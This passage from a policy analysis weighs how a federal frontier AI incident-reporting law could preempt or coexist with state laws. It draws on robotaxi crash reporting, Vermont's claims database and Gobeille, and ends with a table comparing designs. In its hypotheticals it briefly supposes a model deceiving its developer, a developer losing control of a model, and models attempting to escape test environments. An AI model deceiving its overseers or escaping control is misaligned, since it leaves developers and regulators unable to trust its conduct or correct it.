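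Even the lower figure may be too high for fully automated vehicles. NHTSA forecasts 5,425 reportable crashes of such vehicles a year, while California's legislative staff counted 927 in the latest 12 months. At two hours each, 927 reports would take the entire industry 1,854 hours, less than one full-time employee works in a year. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, and the Texas transportation department questioned NHTSA's burden estimates. NHTSA replied that the estimates were averages based on thousands of reports.

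These figures cover only federal reports, so they do not show how long it takes to file with California too. They do suggest that sending a second copy in the same format takes very little extra time, since most of the two hours goes into preparing the first. California's other reports may take much longer because they need data that NHTSA does not request. The frontier AI equivalent of a crash report would take much longer than two hours if engineers had to reconstruct what an AI agent had done over several weeks.

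NHTSA acknowledges that some state requirements duplicate its own, and it wants to "supplant an onerous patchwork" of state laws. It refused to change the federal order to fit state rules and instead encourages states to align their reports with the order. California has now done that for crash data. A federal agency can therefore get much of the benefit of uniformity under a floor if it publishes a usable format early, though it cannot make every state adopt that format.

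#### What one government found and the other missed

The best-known case is a crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The DMV alleged that the video Cruise staff showed it ended before the dragging. Cruise said it had shown the whole video.

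According to the DMV's suspension order, the department learned of the dragging from another government agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Cruise's written crash reports to NHTSA had also left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million federal penalty over them. Cruise also admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine.

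Reporting to two governments did not guarantee an honest account, but contact between them exposed what was missing from one of the reports. This case supports the argument for a second recipient more directly than the West, Texas, explosion does. It also suggests that officials should be able to compare what a company has told each of them. NHTSA cannot give states information that federal law protects as confidential, so California gets more information by collecting reports directly. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company applying for a commercial permit to submit the collision reports it sent NHTSA during the previous year.

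In an earlier case, state and federal regulators handled different parts of the response to the same crash. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. After Pony.ai reported the crash, California suspended the company's permit for driverless testing. NHTSA then investigated the software and found that tiny rounding errors could make the system shut down while the car was moving. Pony.ai recalled and fixed three vehicles. California could act quickly because it controlled the permit, while NHTSA had the power to oversee a recall and the expertise to examine the defect.

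Driverless cars repeatedly stopped in San Francisco traffic, sometimes for hours and sometimes in the way of emergency crews. NHTSA's order did not require reports of these stoppages because the cars had not crashed. California did not require them either until 2026, so the DMV learned of the stoppages from social media and the news. City officials had records of 911 calls and described the problem to state regulators in January 2023. A floor permits additions like California's new duty to report stuck vehicles, which officials imposed after noticing a local problem that the national rule had not anticipated.

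In both self-driving cars and frontier AI, a small industry builds complicated software that it understands far better than officials do, and a state report can largely reuse a federal one. But car crashes happen on public roads, where there are witnesses and police file reports. NHTSA checks companies' reports against those sources, as well as complaints and news coverage. When a model deceives its developer inside a data center, the developer may be the only witness, so two governments could receive the same false account and have no independent way to check it.

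California also has more power over robotaxis than over AI models. Its DMV can withdraw a permit or, under its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, limit the size of a fleet and where it operates. No state frontier law requires a permit to release a model. State officials may learn of a danger from an AI report but have no quick way to stop it, which makes the report less useful to them than a crash report is to the DMV.

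### Vermont's health claims database

In 2005 Vermont decided to build a database of medical claims from almost every source of health coverage in the state. Researchers and officials would use it to study what care people received, what it cost and how well it worked. Insurers and companies that process claims had to submit data regularly in the state's format. Other states created similar databases, and by 2016 at least 18 had laws of this kind, according to Healthcare Dive.

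Liberty Mutual, an insurance company, had a health plan for its own employees. It paid their medical bills itself and hired Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts to process the claims. The plan covered about 80,000 people across the country but only 137 in Vermont. When Vermont demanded the plan's data from Blue Cross, which faced fines of up to $2,000 a day for refusing, Liberty Mutual told Blue Cross not to send the data and sued.

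The dispute concerned ERISA, the federal law that has governed employers' pension and health plans since 1974. ERISA requires these plans to file reports with the Labor Department, and it preempts "any and all State laws" that "relate to" them. State insurance law is exempt from preemption, but a plan that pays its own claims does not count as an insurer. In *Gobeille v. Liberty Mutual* (2016), the Supreme Court held 6–2 that ERISA displaced Vermont's law as applied to such plans, according to SCOTUSblog's *Gobeille v. Liberty Mutual Insurance Company*.

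#### The majority's reasoning

Justice Kennedy began by explaining that the Court could not apply the clause literally, because almost any state law relates to employee benefits in some way. The Court had already limited the clause to state laws that refer to ERISA plans in particular ways or have an impermissible connection with them. A state law has such a connection if it governs a central matter of plan administration or interferes with nationally uniform plan administration.

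Kennedy then reached his conclusion in three steps:

1. Reporting, disclosure and record-keeping are central to ERISA, because officials and employees use them to check how a plan handles its money.
2. Vermont imposed its own reporting duty on the same plans.
3. If Vermont could do that, other states could too, and plans would face different rules, extra costs and possible penalties in each.

The majority called ERISA a "single uniform national scheme" and held that states could not interfere with it, even by imposing largely parallel requirements, according to Faegre Baker Daniels' *Supreme Court Decides Gobeille v. Liberty Mutual Insurance Company*. Liberty Mutual did not have to prove that Vermont's rule had cost it much. It also did not matter that Vermont wanted the data for a different purpose, or that states have traditionally regulated public health.

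Two justices in the majority wrote separately. Justice Thomas doubted that Congress had the constitutional power to preempt state law as broadly as ERISA's clause does. Justice Breyer worried that 50 states could impose 50 conflicting reporting systems, but he suggested that states could ask the Labor Department to collect the data for them or to let them collect it under federal rules.

#### The dissent

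Justice Ginsburg, joined by Justice Sotomayor, dissented, reasoning that the federal and state governments were collecting information for different purposes. ERISA's reports help officials detect mismanagement of a plan, whereas Vermont wanted data on medical care and its cost. Vermont did not tell Liberty Mutual which benefits to offer or how to decide a claim, and Blue Cross already held the data because it had processed the claims. The dissenters would have required proof of a real burden before displacing a state law that served public health.

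Mintz (2016) notes that the details of Vermont's reporting rules were central to the decision and prominent in the dissent. The majority saw the detailed files and prescribed codes as a new layer of plan administration, while Ginsburg, in dissent, saw them as routine electronic records that claims processors were already used to sending.

#### What happened to the databases

After the ruling, states can still require claims data from ordinary insurers, and they still have data from public programs such as Medicaid. But they can no longer compel reporting from employer plans that pay their own claims, which covered about six in ten workers with employer health coverage. Some employers kept reporting voluntarily, while others stopped. The databases became less complete, especially for people who work at large companies, so researchers had a less accurate picture of the prices that private plans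 pay.

No mandatory federal report replaced what the states had lost. In 2016 the Labor Department proposed collecting much more information from health plans, but it never adopted that part. In December 2020 Congress told the department to develop a standard format for sending claims data to states, but plans could still choose whether to send the data.

A federal ceiling on frontier AI reporting could likewise block state reports that federal law doesn't replace. If courts read section 9 of the July FRONTIER Act broadly, states could lose incident reports on smaller models that no federal office would collect. Congress could avoid this by preempting a state reporting duty only where the federal statute requires a similar report from the same company.

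*Gobeille* would also help developers in court if Congress wrote a preemption clause as broad as ERISA's. A state could not save its incident-reporting requirement by showing that compliance took only a few hours or that the report nearly duplicated the federal one. Even Ginsburg's reasoning would help the state less than it helped Vermont, because state and federal AI reports would serve much the same purpose. Under a clause like EPCRA's, the state requirement would survive, however similar the reports. The decision therefore interprets the choice Congress made in ERISA and does not establish that reporting to two governments is unworkable.

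The burdens also differ. A claims database requires regular files covering every doctor's visit and prescription, coded as each state requires. ERISA also protects a very large number of employers, including many without staff to follow other states' laws, and extra administrative costs may leave less money for employees' benefits. A frontier developer would send a few incident reports and quarterly summaries. It would have better reason to object if a state asked for something closer to Vermont's database, such as continuous logs of model behavior in a format no other government uses.

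## Deciding which state duties are stricter, and designs between ceiling and floor

If Congress sets a floor, someone has to decide which state laws are strict enough to remain in force. Under HIPAA, this usually depends on which rule gives patients more privacy or better access to their own records. Reporting duties are harder to rank because they differ in which events a developer must report, how soon, in how much detail, to whom, and whether the public can read the result. A state can easily be stricter than Congress on some of these points and more lenient on others.

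### One developer under two laws

Suppose federal law requires a short report within 72 hours when a developer loses control of a model, while a state allows 15 days but requires a fuller report. The state also requires developers to report near misses, such as a model's attempt to break out of a test environment.

| | Federal duty | State duty |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Loss of control | Loss of control, or an attempt that the developer stopped |
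| Deadline | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Contents | Date, why the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use | The same, plus a timeline, the cause and the developer's corrective steps |

The federal column follows the July U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act. The state is invented, but Utah's HB 286 would also have allowed 15 days to report to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, according to Broadband Breakfast. In the example, the developer loses control of a model on March 1, and in April it stops a different model's attempt to escape.

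One way to apply a floor is to compare the duties one by one, as HIPAA's rules do. The federal 72-hour deadline would displace the state's 15 days because it is stricter, while the state's stricter rules on what triggers a report and what it must contain would survive. The surviving pieces don't make a workable duty, because the developer must still give the state a fuller report on the March incident but the state no longer has a valid deadline for it. If a court applied the federal deadline, the developer would have three days to explain an incident that its engineers might need weeks to reconstruct, which neither government asked for. If the court set no deadline, nobody could say when the report was late.

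A court could avoid this by comparing larger units. Federal law requires no report on the cause of an incident, so a state duty to report the cause has no federal duty to be compared with and can keep its own deadline. The April attempt is an easier case because no federal duty covers it. This reading is sensible, but a statute that displaced only "less stringent" duties would not require it. The result would depend on whether the judge treated the deadline, the report or each item in the report as the duty.

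A court could instead compare the two laws overall, the approach Congress chose for car emissions. The Clean Air Act generally bars states from setting emission standards for new cars, but California can get a waiver if its standards, taken together, are at least as protective as the federal ones. Congress adopted that wording in 1977 so that California could accept a looser limit on carbon monoxide in return for a tighter one on nitrogen oxides.

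Reports are harder to compare than emissions because they have no common unit that engineers can measure. Suppose that in one year the developer loses control of a model twice and stops ten other attempts to escape its control. Federal law requires a short report within three days for each of the two losses of control, while state law requires a fuller report within 15 days for each of the 12 incidents. The federal reports are more useful for warning other companies during an attack, and the state reports are more useful for learning why models misbehave. A judge would have to choose between those purposes, and that choice would decide whether the state keeps or loses its entire law.

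A floor also keeps the federal duty in force whatever happens to the state law, so the Under Secretary gets a report within 72 hours either way. The state law should therefore be judged by whether its report adds anything, rather than as a rival to the federal law.

The easiest test to apply is whether a developer can obey both laws. Here it can obey both by sending the short report to the federal office by March 4 and the fuller one to the state by March 16, and reporting the April attempt only to the state. The whole state law stays in force, and its later deadline creates no conflict. Federal law overrides state law only where the two contradict each other. Keith reports that at the December 1 panel, Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA described a tension of this kind in online safety, where laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they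 could use to do it.

But this test gives developers very little relief. Suppose a second state requires the same short report as the federal government, but allows 15 days. The state duty adds only another recipient, yet the test would leave it in place because a developer can obey both laws. A promise to displace weaker state laws would then have almost no effect. Congress could remove such duplicates by displacing a state duty whenever the federal report already contained everything the state asked for. The law would also have to specify whether a second recipient counts as an addition, and state that a later deadline for additional information does not make a state duty weaker.

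### Who would decide

The July bill does not name anyone to settle disputes over preemption. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking power as "narrow", and that power does not include deciding which state laws survive. Courts would therefore decide, as they probably would under a floor unless Congress chose someone else.

Federal judges are the most independent choice, since neither a state nor the White House can remove them for an unwelcome ruling. But they are slow. Liberty Mutual sued over Vermont's claims database in 2011, and the Supreme Court did not rule until 2016. Lower courts can disagree in the meantime, as they have over CAN-SPAM. The delay would do little harm to a developer if it filed both reports while it sued, but it would harm the state more if a judge suspended the state law at the start of the case.

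Congress could speed this up by sending every dispute to a single court. The July bill already does this for challenges to emergency orders that suspend a model. Only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., may hear them, and it must set a schedule within ten days. States might object to defending their laws in Washington, but they would get one ruling instead of several.

The Commerce Department could decide whether a state duty is stricter before anyone sued, and give every state the same answer. But it would be judging laws that compete with its own rules, and its answers could change with the president. In December 2005 California asked the EPA for a waiver for its greenhouse gas standards for cars. The agency refused in 2008, under President Bush, and agreed in 2009, under President Obama. It withdrew part of a later waiver in 2019 and restored it in 2022. A Commerce Department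 that opposed state AI laws could find that few of them were stricter than its own rules.

Courts might not accept the department's view. Under *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges must interpret statutes themselves and may not defer to an agency merely because its reading is reasonable. If Congress wanted the department's decisions to carry more weight, it would have to give the department explicit authority to make them.

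If a state judged whether its own law was stricter, it would face no delay and would not depend on federal officials, but it would have an interest in finding that the law was. The Clean Air Act partly solves this problem. California decides whether its standards are protective enough, and the EPA can reject that decision only if it is arbitrary, although the agency may refuse a waiver on other grounds. An AI law could let a state certify, with reasons, that its reporting duty adds to the federal one. The duty would then stay in force unless a court found the certification unreasonable.

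Whether state duties apply while they are under review may matter more than who makes the decision. California cannot enforce new car standards until the EPA grants a waiver, so the EPA can block them by not acting. If state reporting duties stayed in force during a review, a slow or hostile department could do less damage. Developers would then risk guessing wrong about which state duties will be upheld, but for an incident report they could usually avoid that risk by sending a copy to the state as well.

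### What Trahan's November proposal says

The published accounts of Trahan's proposal include no test of strictness, and the differences in their wording could change the result in the example above. Lau and colleagues use the phrase "less stringent", which plainly describes the state's deadline. Broadband Breakfast's account uses "more protective", and a judge could still find that this describes the state law as a whole.

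Before the December panel, Broadband Breakfast asked who would decide whether a state law was more protective. Keith's account of the discussion includes no direct answer. Alan Butler of EPIC came closest when he suggested relying on ordinary conflict preemption. Courts would then decide, and their test would be roughly whether a developer can obey both laws, though a judge could still find that a state duty obstructed the federal scheme.

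Critics of a floor also object that it may leave companies with "the same patchwork" they have now. Schruers told the panel that states could define AI products differently and leave developers unsure which rules applied to them. None of the three tests would prevent that, because they compare state duties with the federal one but don't make states use the same definitions. Congress could require states to use the federal definition of a frontier model while letting them add duties for the developers it covers. But states could then do nothing about dangerous smaller models.

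### A ceiling that expires

Congress can bar state rules for a fixed period, after which the bar lapses unless Congress renews it. The June draft's three-year clause would have done this. The aim is to give developers one set of rules while the federal office gets started, then make Congress reconsider.

Temporary ceilings tend to become permanent. In 1998 Congress barred new state taxes on internet access for three years. It extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. In 1996 it also barred several kinds of state credit-reporting law until the start of 2004, and in December 2003 it made that bar permanent. The 2003 law also gave consumers free annual credit reports, a concession that the approaching deadline may have helped consumer groups win.

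In the June draft, the main federal duties would have expired along with the ceiling. Companies would have wanted to renew the ceiling and safety groups would have wanted to renew the duties, so both would probably have continued together. The time limit did not satisfy critics. LawAI, a legal research institute, said Congress should pass a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers, rather than the draft as written.

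The wording also affects how soon states can have new laws in force after a ceiling ends. If a clause only stops states from *enforcing* their laws, legislatures can prepare new ones that take effect the day the ceiling ends. If it also stops them from *adopting* laws, as section 9 of the July bill does, states would have to start drafting after the ceiling ended, and some legislatures would not meet for many months.

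### A ceiling on incident reports and a floor elsewhere

Congress could set one national rule for incident reports and let states exceed the federal rules on safety plans, model reports and audits. Developers would then have one deadline and one recipient for incident reports during an emergency, and fewer offices would hold details that an attacker could use. Congress has split its pesticide and chemical laws by subject in much the same way.

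The main weakness is the boundary between subjects, which states could get around under the July bill's definitions. The bill defines incident reporting as a report to a government body, so a state that could no longer demand a confidential report might require the developer to announce the incident publicly and argue that this was a transparency rule. A public announcement would be worse for security than a confidential report. A state could also require every safety plan to include a promise to notify state officials of incidents. To prevent both workarounds, Congress would need to define the subject closed to states by the information reported, regardless of who receives it.

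On cost alone, this split preempts state law on the wrong subject, because a second audit costs far more than a second incident report. The case for the split depends mainly on the risk of leaks.

### Keeping existing state laws and barring new ones

A grandfather clause protects laws that states passed before a certain date and blocks later ones. The federal credit-reporting statute, for example, names one Massachusetts provision and one California provision on companies that supply data to credit bureaus, and protects them as they stood on September 30, 1996. Applied to frontier AI, such a clause would keep the California, New York and Illinois laws, but developers would not have to comply with a fourth or fifth state law.

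The clause would preserve the flaws in those laws too. If it protected SB 53 only as it stood on the cutoff date, California could not correct the law's narrow definition of a reportable incident after an event like the Hugging Face attack. New York is a harder case because its new AI office can issue rules under an existing statute, and Congress would have to say whether a rule from 2028 counts as part of the old law. People in the other 47 states would depend on federal officials or on what the three states chose to share.

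A future cutoff date could also lead state legislatures to rush to pass laws before Congress finishes. Utah's Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in the coming session. Congress could avoid a rush by choosing a date that has already passed, as California did when it barred local rules in SB 53.

### Allowing only identical state duties

Under this design, a state may write the federal duty into its own law and enforce it, but may not change it. In a June question-and-answer document, Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office named the Clean Air Act and COPPA, the children's online privacy law, as models for shared federal and state enforcement. Both allow some matching state rules. COPPA bars state liability that is "inconsistent" with it, and in *Jones v. Google* (2022) the Ninth Circuit held that people could still bring state-law claims over conduct that also violated COPPA. Under the Clean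 Air Act, other states may adopt California's car standards only if they copy them exactly, so carmakers face at most two sets of standards.

A state law that duplicated the federal duty would let the state enforce it more independently than the July bill does. Under that bill, once a federal suit has paused a state's suit, the state can resume only if the federal case ends without a binding decision on the merits. A state suing under its own statute would not have to wait, unless Congress extended the pause to such suits.

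Identical state and federal laws would soon diverge, though, because the July bill lets the Under Secretary add to the required contents of an incident report by regulation. Once such a rule took effect, a state law that copied the old list would no longer match. A state could adopt the federal duty "as amended", but some state constitutions limit how far a legislature can adopt future federal changes in advance. Even a copied duty could differ in its recipient, since reporting to Cal OES is not literally the same as reporting to the Under Secretary. And even if the copying worked perfectly, no state could fix an outdated federal duty.

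### Substituted compliance

Under substituted compliance, each government keeps its own duty but accepts a report made under the other's rules. Congress has used this approach between federal agencies. A 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure excuses a company from reporting to the federal cybersecurity agency if it must give another federal agency substantially similar information on a similar schedule and the two agencies have agreed to share reports.

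SB 53 contains a version for incident reports. It works in four steps:

1. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to California's, or stricter. The federal rule must be meant to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it need not send any report to California.
2. A developer tells Cal OES that it intends to comply by following the federal rule.
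3. As long as the developer follows that rule, it also complies with California's incident-reporting duty. If it breaks the federal rule, it violates SB 53.
4. Cal OES must withdraw the designation if the federal rule stops meeting the conditions.

Illinois and New York have similar provisions. The July bill's incident rules would probably qualify in California, since they are stricter than SB 53's. But the July ceiling would probably displace the state duty, leaving nothing for the federal report to satisfy. The state provisions are therefore useful only if Congress sets a floor or leaves state law alone.

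California's arrangement does more than save paperwork, because its third step would let the state sue under its own law if a developer failed to report to the Under Secretary and federal officials did nothing. California would not need to opt in to the federal system to do this. However, it might not learn of the failure, because the federal report would not go to Cal OES. The July bill would send reports to attorneys general who opted in, but it does not say whether they could pass them to a state emergency agency. New York avoids this problem by requiring a copy of each federal report, which adds little work for developers.

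Substituted compliance has the same difficulty as the 72-hour example, because deciding whether a federal rule is "substantially equivalent" requires comparing how strict the two rules are. But Cal OES would make that comparison before an incident, so a developer would know in advance whether one report was enough. The weakness is that each state makes its own decision. Cal OES "may" designate a federal rule but does not have to, and three states could reach three different answers.

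Congress could remove that discretion by requiring states to accept the federal report while letting them ask for more, as it did with chemical safety data sheets. In the example, the developer would send the state its 72-hour report and then a supplement on the cause within 15 days.

### The designs compared

The table shows how many initial reports a developer would have to file if a model deceived it in a way that all four laws cover. Without preemption, the developer would have to file five, including two with Illinois. These counts are based on the assumptions that Congress enacts the July bill's reporting duties and that "new" in section 9 means "additional".

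| Design | Duplicate filings | State power when federal officials do not act | Legal certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ceiling (July text) | 1 report | States that opt in can sue over the federal duty but cannot add to it | Moderate; "new" needs a definition |
| Floor | Up to 5 | Full | Low until Congress or the courts choose a test of strictness |
| Ceiling that expires | 1 until expiry, then up to 5 | Limited to federal duties until expiry, then full | High at first, lower as expiry approaches |
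| Ceiling on incident reports, floor elsewhere | 1, but possibly several audits | Limited on incidents, full on plans and audits | Moderate; disputes over which subject a duty belongs to |
| Existing state laws kept, new ones barred | 5, with no more to come | Strong in three states, limited in the other 47 | High if the statute sets a date and covers amendments and agency rules |
| Identical state duties only | 1, or more if states may name their own offices as recipients | States can enforce the duty but cannot update it | High until the federal rule changes |
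| Substituted compliance under a floor | 2 if all three states accept the federal report | Strong, if states keep their own penalties and can withdraw acceptance | High once each state has decided |
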